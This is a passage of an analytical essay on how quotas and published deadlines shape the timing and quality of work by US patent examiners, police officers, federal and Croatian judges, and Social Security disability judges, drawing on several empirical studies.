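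Its 2015 report has one number that seems to bear directly on quality. From fiscal 2009 to early 2014, the office's quality reviewers found more than 150 errors in decisions by examiners who end-loaded. But the report does not say how many of these decisions they checked or give the error rate for other examiners, so it is hard to conclude much from the figure. The office could not work out the effect of end-loading from its own checks because of the gaps in supervisors' records.

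In a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examiners said the US patent office still rewarded speed and quantity over quality, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025).

### What changed when examiners went home

The patent office let examiners start working from home at different times, which provided a natural test of how supervision affects the rush. Its largest home-working programme began in 2006 with 500 examiners and had more than 2,600 by 2011. Participants worked from home at least four days a week and gave up their desks at headquarters. To qualify, an examiner needed two years at the office, good ratings and a grade of at least GS-12.

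Frakes and Wasserman used freedom of information requests to find out when each examiner started working from home. They tracked the share of each examiner's first actions that came on the last day of the quota period, from four years before the move to four years after it, and compared it with the share for examiners who had not changed their arrangements. Examiners who choose to work from home may differ from those who don't, but the comparison accounts for this if the two groups' shares would have followed similar trends without the move. The trends were similar before the move.

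After the move, the last-day share immediately rose by 7 percentage points, or about 14%. The size of the applicants and the share with earlier foreign filings changed little, so examiners don't seem to have received a different mix of cases. The increase faded over several years, perhaps because examiners learned to manage their time at home.

The gap between first-action allowance rates on the last day and on other days widened after the move, which Frakes and Wasserman take as a sign of more shotgun rejections. But the gap had started widening before the move. Their detailed estimates also show that most of the initial widening came from the allowance rate on other days, which rose by about 3 points between the year before the move and the year of the move, while the last-day rate fell by less than 1.

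More hasty rejections should have reduced the total share of applications allowed at the first action, but by a rough calculation from these estimates, that share barely changed. Examiners could produce the same pattern by sending off clear allowances early and keeping more of the other applications until the deadline. The gap also kept growing after the last-day share had returned to its old level, so it probably reflects more than the size of the rush.

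The home-working test is good evidence that supervision affects when examiners submit their work, but weaker evidence that more of their last-day rejections became careless.

### Other explanations for the rush

Some of the other explanations account for when the decisions are made but not for what happens to the applications later. Batching, whether by examiners or by their supervisors, doesn't explain why last-day decisions lead to longer examinations. If examiners left easy applications to the end, and more of those were easy rejections, the gap in allowances should last until the final decision, but it mostly closes by then.

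Examiners who are catching up after a slow start could also reject applications hastily. This explanation accounts for almost everything except the effect of working from home, which shouldn't make examiners misjudge their time more than before, though it might if they no longer have colleagues to ask for help.

Frakes and Wasserman don't consider the bonus threshold as a separate explanation for the rush. An examiner close to 110% of her goal has a good reason to complete a few more first actions at the end of the quarter, even if she never procrastinates. They could have checked whether the rush was larger among examiners just below the threshold.

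Frakes and Wasserman also tested whether examiners merely change the order of their cases. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a field, so an examiner's applications should be no harder in a year when she end-loads a lot than in a year when she end-loads little. If she only reorders them, the share she allows over the whole year should stay the same. Frakes and Wasserman therefore used the examiner's end-loading rate on her other applications that year to predict whether each application would get its first action on the last day. They estimate that a last-day first action lowers the chance of an immediate allowance by 7.6 percentage points and lengthens the examination by about 35 days. Both effects are somewhat smaller than before but still large.

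That is strong evidence against pure reordering. But some other change in the examiner's life or workload could have made her submit late and reject more in the same year. An examiner might also save close cases for last and then reject them to get more time. This changes her decisions as well as their order, so a year in which she did it more would also have fewer immediate allowances.

Frakes and Wasserman concede in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020) that end-loading alone does not prove procrastination. In their 2024 paper, they also accept that some of the clustering and some of the last-day rejections may come from examiners who hold borderline applications until the end of the fortnight and then reject them to gain another round of examination. These examiners may hope to find an older publication that settles the matter.

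They still call this time mismanagement. The office gives examiners a fixed number of hours per application and tells them to allow the application if they find no reason to reject it in that time. An examiner who rejects an application to get more time breaks that rule and makes the application take longer. They add that putting off close cases may itself be a kind of procrastination, because close cases are unpleasant.

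The distinction may matter little to an office that wants a smaller backlog, but it matters a good deal for the quality of decisions. An examiner who rejects a doubtful application so that she can search again may prevent a bad patent, whereas one who rejects it because she spent the fortnight avoiding her work just wastes the applicant's time. The nearly equal final allowance rates don't show which is more common, since a careful second look could produce them in either case.

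### How many examiners are present-biased?

Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura tried to estimate present bias for each examiner. They studied 710 examiners in biotechnology and organic chemistry from 2001 to 2009 and counted a first action as a failure if a second non-final rejection followed. They found that the failure rate was about 1.5 times as high at the end of a two-week period as at the beginning.

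The evidence for present bias comes from public holidays. Examiners issued about as many first actions in fortnights with a holiday as in normal ones, so they had less time for each, and their work was slightly worse on average. But the examiners who failed most often in normal fortnights had the smallest increase in failures, as present bias predicts. If they had simply lacked ability, their failures should have increased the most when they had less time.

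From this pattern they estimated each examiner's present-bias factor, β, and found a median of 0.60. About 70% of examiners counted as present-biased, meaning that the whole 95% range of plausible values for their β was below 1.

The estimates had some success predicting delays that the researchers had not used to make them. When the patent office takes too long on an application, it has to add days to the life of the resulting patent. Examiners with stronger estimated bias caused longer extensions, including on applications they handled from 2010 to 2018, after the period used for the estimates.

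But the model assumes that every examiner values the reward for meeting the quota equally. An examiner who cares less about it would also work fewer hours and make more mistakes, so the model's estimate of present bias probably includes some of this indifference. The 70% figure comes from one technical field, so it may not hold for the whole office.

In the simple model from the previous section, a β of 0.60 also produces only part of the rush. A reviewer with that value does about 23% of her work on the last day, less than half the examiners' actual share. The comparison is rough because the Keio model makes different assumptions about tiredness and rewards, but it supports the view that procrastination accounts for a large part of the rush and that something else contributes.

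Among examiners who joined between 2001 and 2009, those who left within five years tended to have less present bias than those who stayed. Nakajima and colleagues inferred departures from gaps in the examination records, so they may have counted a few people who moved into management as having left. If the pattern is real, turnover was gradually increasing the share of procrastinators in the office.

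## Do police officers write more tickets at the end of the month?

Many American drivers believe that police officers write more tickets at the end of the month to meet a quota. In McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas*, a former New York officer recalls people shouting from their windows at month-end to warn others to move their cars. *When do cops give out the most speeding tickets?* describes a count of about 57,000 tickets issued in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2017 and early 2018. According to Big Think, which seems to describe the same count, the last four days of the month were among the five busiest. This gives the belief some crude support, but the 1st ranked third, which doesn't fit a month-end quota as well.

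More careful studies have conflicting results. Officers in one New York precinct wrote slightly more tickets in the second half of the month, but officers across the city made fewer arrests during that half. State troopers seem to have written the most tickets around the 20th.

Another difference is that police officers on patrol have to find many of their cases, while patent examiners receive theirs from a backlog that never runs out. An examiner in a hurry can only decide existing applications faster, but an officer can create cases, for example by ticketing drivers she would normally let off with a warning. She may also look for violations and find none, so leaving the month's work until the last few days is riskier for her than for an examiner.

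In Phoenix, a body camera recorded an officer worrying that she would lose her place on her squad if she didn't make an arrest for drunk or drugged driving. She said she couldn't just conjure one up, and a colleague answered that she could. The colleague had just stopped a woman who was arrested on suspicion of driving on drugs, although she passed a breath test. The woman no longer faces charges and has filed a lawsuit. The police department says it has no quota for such arrests.

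### Quotas by another name

At least 26 states ban police quotas, according to Brennan Center for Justice figures cited by McDowell News. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) cites a 2017 survey in which about 37% of officers said their department had some sort of arrest or ticket quota. Most of these officers described it as an informal expectation.

New York shows how a quota can survive a ban. State law forbids departments to punish an officer for missing a set number of tickets, arrests or stops in a given period, but it lets supervisors consider how productive she has been. In October 2011 the New York Police Department (NYPD) ordered supervisors to set "performance goals" covering arrests, summonses and street stops, as NYCLU's *New NYPD 'Enforcement Goals' Seem Like Quotas* describes. Auerbach (2017), in *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?*,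 explains the timetable:

1. On the 7th, 14th and 21st of each month, a supervisor assessed each officer's productivity.
2. At the end of the month, the supervisor rated her effective or ineffective.
3. At the end of each quarter, the supervisor's own managers rated the supervisor.

Officers with low numbers could lose out on assignments, promotions, overtime and time off, according to the monitor who oversees court-ordered reforms of the NYPD (NYPD Monitor, 2022). The city's labour board found that monthly and quarterly reports were also the main basis for an officer's annual evaluation (BCB, 2013).

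Without naming a number, supervisors could compare each officer with her peers and press the slower ones to catch up, which raised the average and put pressure on whoever was slowest next. Auerbach calls this a "ticket race." Federal judge Shira Scheindlin wrote in 2013 that it was hard to see any difference between the New York police department's goals and a quota. By April 2015 the department was preparing a new evaluation system that relied less on numbers, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD to Change How It Evaluates Officers* (2015).

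### Traffic tickets in one precinct

Auerbach obtained records of every parking and moving-traffic ticket in New York City from 2014 and 2015, but analysed only those from the 81st precinct, in Brooklyn. An officer there, Adrian Schoolcraft, had earlier recorded his supervisor telling officers how many tickets to write each week for offences such as double-parking.

Officers in the precinct wrote 6% more tickets per day from the 15th onwards than in the first two weeks. Collisions did not rise, so busier roads probably don't explain the increase. But once Auerbach adjusted for the officer, the weekday, holidays, the month and collisions, ticketing no longer differed significantly between the four review periods. Ticketing was also higher in March, June and September, when supervisors faced their own quarterly ratings.

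Auerbach then asked whether an officer's ticket count relative to her peers affected how quickly she wrote tickets afterward. In the model, an officer who finished one review period five tickets below her peers wrote tickets at about 10% above the average rate in the next. An officer level with her peers wrote them at about 20% below the average rate, and one who was five tickets ahead wrote them at about 30% below it. Officers seem to speed up when they fall behind and slow down when they are ahead.

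Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Auerbach reports that officers behind their peers account for the whole late-month increase. But the code printed with the paper counts nobody as behind in the first week of a month, because there is no earlier week to compare. The "behind" group's total therefore covers one week of tickets in the first half of the month and more than two in the second, so it would rise even if nobody changed pace.

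Another weakness of the model is that it treats an officer as available on nearly every day of any month in which she wrote a ticket. If she takes a week's holiday, she seems to fall behind and then speed up, even though she has only returned to work. Auerbach acknowledges that rotating schedules could have a similar effect but thinks this unlikely, since nothing suggests that the schedules follow the review dates.

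### Stops and arrests across the city

*The Early Bird Gets the Worm* (Cauley, 2018) found the opposite pattern in a much larger set of records, covering more than 5 million times that New York officers stopped and questioned people on the street from 2003 to 2016. Cauley calculated each day's share of a precinct's monthly activity, then compared the last 14 days of the month with the first 14, adjusting for weather, daylight, weekdays and holidays. In the last two weeks, officers made 10.1% fewer arrests, issued 6.9% fewer summonses and made 3.3% fewer stops that led to neither.

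Cauley thinks officers do more early in the month because they can't be sure of finding enough cases later. On a secret recording from the 41st precinct, an officer refers to one arrest and 20 summonses a month. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance on any shift of finding someone she can properly arrest. Her chance of ending the month without an arrest is about 12% (0.9²⁰) if she starts looking with 20 shifts left, and about 59% (0.9⁵) if she waits until the last five. Once she has made one arrest, she has little reason to look for another.

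Changes in crime could instead explain the drop. Many welfare payments arrive early in the month, and some recipients may then buy drugs. Drug arrests did fall the most, by 13.6%, compared with 4.9% for theft and similar crimes and 3.9% for violent crimes. But total arrests fell by about the same amount in precincts where few households received welfare.

Cauley also compared arrests that followed calls from the public with arrests that officers initiated themselves. Calls are harder to ignore, so if officers were easing off, calls should account for a larger share of arrests late in the month. Their share rose from 18.5% to about 19.3%. But since all arrests fell by 10.1%, arrests after calls must also have fallen, by about 6%, compared with 11% for officer-initiated arrests. Some of the decline therefore probably has another cause, such as less crime.

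The data don't include court outcomes, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the arrests. The nearest measure is the share of stops that led to an arrest or summons. By a rough calculation from Cauley's figures, it fell from about 12.4% in the first two weeks of the month to 11.8% in the last two. This drop doesn't show whether the arrests were any less justified.

The records also leave out ordinary traffic tickets, so they could not show a month-end rush in those. One whistleblower, Derick Waller, said that officers who were short of arrests or summonses at the end of the month went "hunting" for minor offences. Cauley accepts that some officers may do this even if the average officer does the reverse.

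### State troopers before and after a ban

The economist Griffin Edwards told McDowell News that his research on state highway patrols should "dispel this rumor" of a month-end increase. The research appears to be an appendix to his article with Rushin. It plots the average number of tickets on each day of the month in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, before and after each state restricted ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. Before the restrictions, daily tickets generally rose until about the 20th and then fell steadily. Afterwards, they stayed mostly level until the last few days.

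The article is much more cautious than the quotation. Edwards and Rushin describe the trends as modest and not statistically significant. They also can't be certain that supervisors in these patrols used quotas before the laws changed, and they assume that any quotas followed the calendar month. The plots don't support the popular belief, but they are too weak as evidence to refute it.

### How the findings could fit together

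A department's ticket totals may not show how each officer's pace changes over the month. Suppose every officer must write 20 tickets in a four-week month and stops at 20. Early starters write 8, 8, 4 and 0 tickets in the four weeks, and late starters write 2, 2, 6 and 10. The table shows the weekly totals for a precinct of ten officers.

| Officers | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
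| 6 early, 4 late | 56 | 56 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 early, 5 late | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 early, 6 late | 44 | 44 | 52 | 60 |

With five officers of each kind, the total is flat even though half the officers write half their tickets in the last week. If one officer changed habits, the total would rise or fall at the end of the month. The total can therefore stay flat or fall even when officers who are behind rush to catch up, and those are the officers the popular belief is about. To find them, researchers need to follow individual officers, which Edwards and Rushin wanted to do but couldn't because they lacked reliable officer identifiers.

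The type of case probably matters too. Finding someone to arrest depends on luck, whereas a city officer can nearly always find a double-parked car. Officers therefore have reason to look for arrests early and leave parking tickets until later, which would fit both Cauley's fall in arrests and Auerbach's rise in tickets.

Some quotas are set by the hour or the shift, which gives officers no reason to rush at the end of the month. Edwards and Rushin mention a police chief in Windsor, Virginia, who told officers to write at least two tickets an hour while a federal grant was paying for their time. In Rockford, Michigan, the department reportedly expected two stops per ten-hour shift.

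New York's interim reviews may also have spread the pressure through the month. Auerbach's comparison of whole review periods would miss a rush in the day or two before each review. But interim reviews can't explain most of Cauley's pattern, because the data behind it start more than eight years before the 2011 order.

### Do quotas make police work worse?

In the main part of their article, Edwards and Rushin examined what happened to police work after states restricted quotas. They used about 32.6 million traffic stops to compare the four highway patrols with six in states without a ban, and looked separately at street stops in New York City.

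The restrictions did not reduce ticketing. The share of traffic stops that ended in a ticket, normally about 44%, rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to the other states. In New York, street stops changed little after the state extended its ban to cover them in 2010, and did not fall sharply until about 2012, amid protests and a major lawsuit.

Edwards and Rushin suggest that the laws left supervisors too much discretion. Illinois, for instance, bans ticket quotas but lets departments judge officers by their "points of contact," which include traffic stops. Departments can also circulate everyone's figures and let officers compete. Unlike a fixed quota, this comparison gives officers no point at which they have done enough.

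The quality of stops may have improved. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the two states with suitable data, officers found drugs or other contraband in three to five more stops per thousand after the restrictions, on top of a normal rate of about six. Edwards and Rushin take this as possible evidence that officers were choosing their stops better. But the measure counts finds per stop, not per search, so it would also rise if officers searched more of the cars they stopped.

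The article's appendix gives another reason for doubt. Edwards and Rushin reran the analysis more than 500 times with randomly chosen dates for the laws. The estimated increase in the rate of finds averaged 0.2 percentage points with the random dates, compared with 0.3 with the real ones. They also cite Bronstein, who found that New York's ban did not seem to improve the quality of police work, as measured by how many cases were dismissed at an early court hearing.

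None of these results can show whether officers rush at the end of the month. In their main analysis, Edwards and Rushin count traffic tickets by month and New York stops by quarter, so a quota ban could remove a large month-end rush without changing either total.

The end of a shift offers better evidence on how officers choose their cases. Chalfin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector*, linked arrests in Dallas from 2015 to early 2019 to officers' shifts and court records. Processing an arrest takes several hours, so a late one usually means overtime, worth an extra $180 on average. Officers nevertheless made about 30% fewer arrests towards the end of a shift, and those arrests were more likely to end in conviction. *Tough Shift*, a study of 291,352 traffic citations in Phoenix, similarly found about 25% fewer citations near the end of a shift, with more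 violations per stop.

When a new case would take up their evening, officers seem to drop the weakest cases first. An officer short of her target at the end of the month has the opposite incentive, and would presumably add weak cases she would otherwise let go. The New York studies can't test this, because neither tracks what happened to the tickets or arrests in court.

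## What do federal judges do before their backlogs are published?

US federal judges decide far more motions than usual at the end of March and the end of September, when the courts draw up a public list of each judge's overdue work. They do this even though they have no quota, hold their posts for life, and earn a fixed salary with no bonus for working faster.

### The six-month list

The list dates from the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990. It covers civil cases more than three years old and civil motions (requests for a ruling, such as a dismissal of the case) pending for more than six months. According to *Nudges for Judges*, a Brookings Institution task force had proposed quarterly reports on motions that had waited only 30, 60 or 90 days.

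The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2025) shows 9,345 overdue motions nationwide on 30 September 2025. One judge in Washington, D.C., had 83, while several of her colleagues had none. Judges can give reasons for a delay. The most common reasons for the 9,545 motions in the office's *September 2023 Civil Justice Reform Act* (2023) were that the judge was waiting for materials (2,161 motions), had a heavy caseload (2,137) or already had a decision in draft (2,034).

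These judges face almost no pressure except publicity. The list is online and the press sometimes covers it, and some courts remind judges which motions are about to appear on it, as JD Supra's *When Will the Judge Decide My Motion* explains. One judge called the list a "report of shame." Colleagues occasionally intervene, as in 2017, when a chief judge in Mississippi stopped giving new civil cases to a judge with more than fifty motions over six months old.

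Magistrate judges, who assist the life-tenured judges, have more to lose because they need reappointment every eight years. Colorado Politics (2023) found that those in Colorado typically had no overdue motions, although lawyers said magistrate judges handle fewer of the motions that can end a case.

The list records only what is still undecided on the reporting date. A judge can leave a motion undecided for eleven months and keep it off the list by deciding it on 30 September. If she misses that date, the motion goes on the list, but it can't count against her again until 31 March.

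### When a motion starts to count

The six-month period starts 30 days after filing, and the courts compile the list only twice a year, so filing a few days later can give a judge about six more months.

| Filed | Becomes pending | Pending for six months | First possible list | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 27 March | 27 September | 30 September | About 7 months |
| 4 March | 3 April | 3 October | 31 March next year | About 13 months |
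| 15 May | 14 June | 14 December | 31 March next year | About 10½ months |

Judges have much more time before the list's deadline to decide motions filed on or after 1 March or 30 August than motions filed just before those dates. Both major studies of the list compare motions filed just before and just after such a cut-off, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike.

They concentrate on motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial. Defendants file about twice as many as plaintiffs. A ruling takes a little over five months on average. About 32% of the motions take between six and thirteen months and only 4% take longer, so most are decided too early to appear on the published list.

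### The first large study

*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 to compare the weeks of 31 March and 30 September with other weeks, before and after the law requiring the list took effect. Under the law, judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before the list.

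On Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, a review of a 2018 draft reports that the three-year rule had no effect on how quickly cases closed overall, despite the spike in closures. Judges already finished most cases within three years.

De Figueiredo and colleagues found that the list shortened the time taken to decide a motion by an average of 10 to 30 days. They read and coded the records of 758 summary judgment motions filed in August and September 2011. A judge had until 31 March 2012 to decide a motion filed on 29 August, but until 30 September 2012 for one filed on 31 August. Motions with the least pressing deadlines took longer than they would have without the list.

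Once judges had missed a motion's deadline, they may also have felt less pressure to decide it and put it aside. According to Jotwell, about a fifth of the August motions that reached the March list were still undecided three weeks before the next list. But motions that miss one deadline are probably harder than most, and some would have waited that long anyway.

The draft also found that rulings near the list date were 18% more likely to favour defendants, and that appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases closed in list weeks. The deadline may not have caused either difference, because motions decided just before the list are older than others and probably more often difficult. The published article rightly calls its evidence of errors suggestive.

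In *Nudges for Judges*, motions decided in the two weeks before a backlog list had waited 7.6 months on average, compared with 4.9 months for the rest. Parties appealed 29% of these rulings and 21% of the others. Judges granted 47% of these motions in full and 15% in part, compared with 49% and 13% of the others.

In the same comparison, about 15% of the motions fall in the four weeks before the two lists, compared with about 8% at an even pace. The rush therefore has an excess mass of about 0.9. This is only approximate, because the total seems to include motions whose rulings the researcher could not find.

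### Comparing motions filed a few days apart

*Nudges for Judges* is an early draft of Petkun's 2026 study, and *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* is a 2025 version. Petkun wrote a program to search court records for summary judgment motions filed from 2005 to 2014. It found 475,840 motions and identified the ruling for 53% of them. Many of the rest probably never received a ruling, for example because the parties settled first.

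The main method is a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in an outcome where a rule changes sharply. Here it works roughly like this:

1. Count the days between each motion's filing date and the nearest cut-off, 1 March or 30 August.
2. Keep the motions filed within about 39 days of a cut-off. There are about 90,000.
3. Fit one line to the waiting times of motions filed before the cut-off and another to those filed after it, giving more weight to motions close to it.
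4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

As an equation, this is

months to ruling = a + b × (filed after the cut-off) + f(days from the cut-off) + controls + error

where "filed after the cut-off" is 1 or 0, and f allows for gradual changes over the year. The number of interest is b, the jump. *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* puts it at about 0.77 months, or 23 days. Since the average wait is 5.4 months, judges decide the most exposed motions about 14% faster than the least exposed.

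Lawyers could spoil the comparison by choosing filing dates with the list in mind. Petkun thinks this unlikely, because court schedules set months earlier often determine when a lawyer can file. Leaving out all motions filed within 18 days of a cut-off barely changes the estimate, so a few lawyers choosing their filing dates around it can't explain the result. The motions on either side of a cut-off are similar, but those filed after it include about two percentage points fewer prisoners' rights cases, and their judges are about four months younger on average.

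Petkun also moved the cut-offs to false dates, where there should be no jump. Moving them by one month in either direction produced almost no jump. Moving them two months later produced a jump of about a quarter of a month in the opposite direction, which suggests some seasonal noise, but not enough to explain the main result.

The missing ruling dates are a bigger concern. When Petkun used the date the case closed in place of an unknown ruling date, the estimated jump ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 months, depending on the details, and was too imprecise to rule out zero. In a simpler regression on the same filled-in data, each additional month before a possible listing still added about a tenth of a month to the wait. So the speed-up is probably real, but 14% is only a rough estimate of its size.

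Petkun also found that the filing date had some effect on motions in habeas cases, in which prisoners challenge their detention, even though these motions are generally exempt from the list. Judges may apply the same dates to all their work out of habit, or something else may change around the cut-offs.

The effect was larger among younger, non-white and female judges. *Nudges for Judges* suggests that younger judges care more about the list because they have a better chance of promotion to an appeals court and more years to enjoy it. If so, life tenure doesn't remove career incentives entirely.

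### Why a 14% gap saves only about 4%

Petkun estimates that the list reduces the total time motions spend waiting by only about 4%, or roughly a week per motion. The 14% figure is much larger because it comes from comparing motions that have seven months before a possible listing with motions that have thirteen, whereas the 4% comes from comparing all motions under the present system with an estimate of how long they would take without the list.

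Most motions are less exposed than those filed just before a cut-off. The average motion has about ten months before it would appear in a published backlog, halfway between the extremes. If the effect grows steadily with exposure, the average motion should gain about 7% over the least exposed ones.

Judges may also speed up some motions by delaying others. Suppose a judge would take 5.6 months to decide each of two motions if there were no list. With the list, she decides the one with the earlier deadline in 5.0 months and the other in 5.8. The gap between them is 0.8 months, or 14% of the longer wait, but the average wait has fallen only from 5.6 months to 5.4, a little under 4%.

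De Figueiredo and colleagues' finding that some motions take longer supports this explanation. It also casts doubt on the 4% estimate, because Petkun's no-list curve comes from the motions with the most distant deadlines. If judges postpone these motions to deal with more urgent ones, the curve shows slower decisions than judges would make without the list, and the true saving is less than 4%.

The published study finds that delays after the ruling partly offset even that saving, whereas the 2021 draft had reported that the list shortened whole cases by a similar amount. Some of the later delay may arise when an appeals court overturns a quick ruling, which can send the case back to the same judge.

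### More reversals with the same outcomes

In *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*, the shares of motions that judges grant and deny differ by only one or two percentage points across the cut-off, which could easily be chance. Using a simple regression, Petkun could reproduce de Figueiredo and colleagues' finding that defendants win more often, but could not do so with the comparison around the cut-offs. These results give little reason to think that the deadline systematically favours one side.

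When parties appeal, higher courts uphold rulings on the less exposed motions 3 to 5 percentage points more often than rulings on the more exposed ones. This result is weaker than the one on speed. Some versions of the estimate are not statistically significant, and the difference disappears when Petkun looks only at motions filed within seven days of a cut-off, though that leaves few appeals to compare. The 2021 draft called the evidence on quality mixed.

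Law Street Media, using data from the legal search service Docket Alarm, reported similar outcomes in September 2022 and the five months before it, which seems to be evidence for the opposite. Judges granted 52% of summary judgment motions in September and 53% in the earlier months. They denied 29% in September and 32% in the earlier months.

But a judge can make more mistakes while granting about the same number of motions. Suppose she grants 50 motions out of 100 and gets five of the grants and five of the denials wrong. If haste raises this to eight of each, she still grants 50 but makes 16 mistakes instead of ten.

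The effect on appeals is also too small to show up in the totals. Parties appeal roughly 27% of these rulings, so a four-point difference among appealed rulings amounts to about one more ruling that fails on appeal per 100 motions. Even if every one of those mistakes were a wrongful grant, the share of motions granted would rise by only one point.

The Docket Alarm comparison is further limited because it covers a single reporting period and treats all of September as the deadline, although the spike is on the 30th. The share of motions neither granted nor denied outright also rose, from 15% to 19%. Petkun's data have a similar, smaller increase in partial grants just before the list. These increases need not be due to haste, since older motions may raise more complicated questions.

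### Clearing a motion without settling it

A judge could also shorten her list without settling anything. For example, she could deny a motion but allow the party to file it again, which would restart the clock. Petkun's data don't distinguish these denials from ordinary ones, because they record rulings only as granted, denied, partly granted or moot.

The results suggest that judges don't often use such denials to beat the deadline. If they did, they should deny noticeably more of the most exposed motions, and they don't. A small number of these denials would be hard to detect, though, and could contribute to the later delays.

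Referring a motion to a magistrate judge doesn't help a district judge much either. The magistrate judge gets a new period of six months plus 30 days, but if they miss that deadline, the motion appears under both judges' names.

Some judges issue a very brief ruling instead. *Nudges for Judges* cites a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court reviewed a three-line order granting summary judgment. The appeals court suggested that the judge, who issued the order on 31 March, had drafted it hastily to stay off the list. A ruling like this decides the motion, but it gives the losing party little explanation and the appeals court little to review.

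### Croatian judges and their monthly reviews

Croatian judges have a formal quota, like staff in some benefit and asylum offices. Each year the justice ministry assigns points to different kinds of case and sets how many a judge must earn. A judge in a municipal civil court needs the equivalent of about 165 standard cases. Court presidents review progress every month and send written warnings to judges who fall behind. A judge can lose her job for repeatedly earning less than 80% of the target, while exceeding it improves her chances of promotion.

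Chen and Nagarathinam's *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* covers about 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that Croatian courts decided from 2010 to 2016. Judges closed about 60% more cases than the daily average on the second-to-last day of the month and about twice the average on the last day. The pattern appeared every year and in all three kinds of court in the study. As at the patent office, judges have a large backlog, including cases that need only a final revision or a written opinion, so they always have cases they can finish quickly.

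Decisions made in the last ten days of each month came sooner after the final hearing, and parties were about 9% more likely to appeal them. Parties appeal only about 4.3% of decisions, so this is roughly four more appeals per 1,000 decisions. The ten-day window also includes many decisions made before the main surge.

Chen and Nagarathinam argue that the choice of cases can't explain the increase in appeals. A judge who wanted to raise her count would save easy cases for the deadline, and parties should appeal those less. If she were saving hard cases, the time between the hearing and the decision should be longer. This is reasonable, but they overlook how the cases end. Parties have little to appeal after a settlement, so if more of the late closures were contested judgments, appeals would rise even if the judges took just as much care. The study controls for the size of the claim, the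 category of case and the parties' roles, but apparently not for whether the case ended in a judgment or a settlement. It also counts appeals instead of reversals, so it can't show that more of the late decisions were wrong.

Companies that were defendants had profits about a third lower after a ruling late in the month than those with earlier rulings. In the main estimate, profits rose by almost half after the case among companies with earlier rulings and barely changed among those with late ones.

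A few more appeals per 1,000 cases could not plausibly cause such a large difference. Chen and Nagarathinam found no similar gap between the two groups before the rulings, which makes a long-standing difference between the companies less likely. Even so, a ruling on the 25th instead of the 15th seems unlikely to cost a typical company a third of its profit. The companies or their cases probably differ in some way that the study does not capture.

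## What happens when benefit and asylum offices must hit a year-end number?

Judges who hear US disability appeals and UK asylum officials have both responded to yearly counts. The judges recorded about an eighth of their usual number of decisions in the last week of September 2011, which didn't count toward any year. The UK officials had a promise to meet by 31 December 2023, and they cleared more than 27,000 old asylum claims in the last two months of that year.

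### Five hundred cases a year

The judges work for the Social Security Administration (SSA) and hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. Since 2007 the agency has expected every judge who is available all year to complete 500 to 700 cases, or roughly 10 to 13 a week, counting both decisions and dismissals. The agency calls the 500 a goal, not a quota.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no record of how the Social Security Administration had chosen its target of 500 cases a year per judge (*Social Security Disability*, 2021). Fewer than half of the judges had completed 500 cases in any of the three years before the target took effect. Among fully available judges, 81% reached 500 in 2019 and 18% did in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices.

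Federal law exempts these judges from formal performance appraisals, so the agency pressures them in other ways. It can order a judge to move slow cases along, reprimand her if she doesn't, or stop her working from home. From 2008 to 2020 it reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and removed two of them. The Social Security Administration's *ALJ Disposition Data* also lists every judge's yearly total by name, which gives judges a reputation to protect, much as the six-month list does in the federal courts.

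### The week that counted for neither year

The agency divided its year into 52 whole weeks, or 364 days, so every five or six years it had a week left over. Since at least 1983, it had not counted work done in this 53rd week toward the total for either that year or the next. In 2011, week 53 ran from 24 to 30 September.

This rule gave judges an unusually strong incentive to hold work over to the next year. Suppose a judge has ten decisions ready to sign in the last week of September and cares only about reaching 500 cases each year.

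| Cases completed before the last week | If the week counts toward the old year | If the week counts toward neither year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 | Holds all ten, because she will miss 500 anyway | Holds all ten |
| 495 | Signs five and holds five | Holds all ten |
| 505 | Holds all ten, because she has already reached 500 | Holds all ten |

In an ordinary year, a judge who also cares a little about her claimants has no strong reason to delay a decision, since it counts once whether she signs it this week or next. But decisions she signs in week 53 never count, so if she holds them until Monday 3 October, she starts the new year with a full week's work already done.

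On 6 October 2011, a U.S. House committee asked the Social Security Administration's inspector general whether managers had told judges and staff to set cases aside that week. The inspector general's report, *Oversight of the Year-end Hearings Process* (2012), gives the number of cases judges completed nationwide each week.

| Week ending (2011) | Cases completed | Same week in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
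| 2 September | 10,789 | 9,358 |
| 9 September | 10,833 | 10,048 |
| 16 September | 16,436 | 15,205 |
| 23 September (last week of the counted year) | 25,332 | 25,006 |
| 30 September (week 53) | 1,861 | 7,534 |
| 7 October | 14,274 | 12,168 |
| 14 October | 12,399 | 10,292 |
| 21 October | 15,170 | 14,843 |
| 28 October | 22,853 | 24,391 |

The auditors found a drop of 87.8% in week 53 compared with an average week. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the judges also have monthly goals and the first week after a month closes is always slow. Compared with the same week in 2010, which began a new counted year, the drop was 75%.

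The table also shows an ordinary monthly rush. Judges completed 40% of September's cases in the last of its four counted weeks, an excess mass of 0.6. August's share was 39%, so the end of the year added very little to the usual end of the month. There is also no sign that judges normally save decisions for the new year, since the first week of the new year in 2010 was slower than the first week of September.

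### What the auditors confirmed

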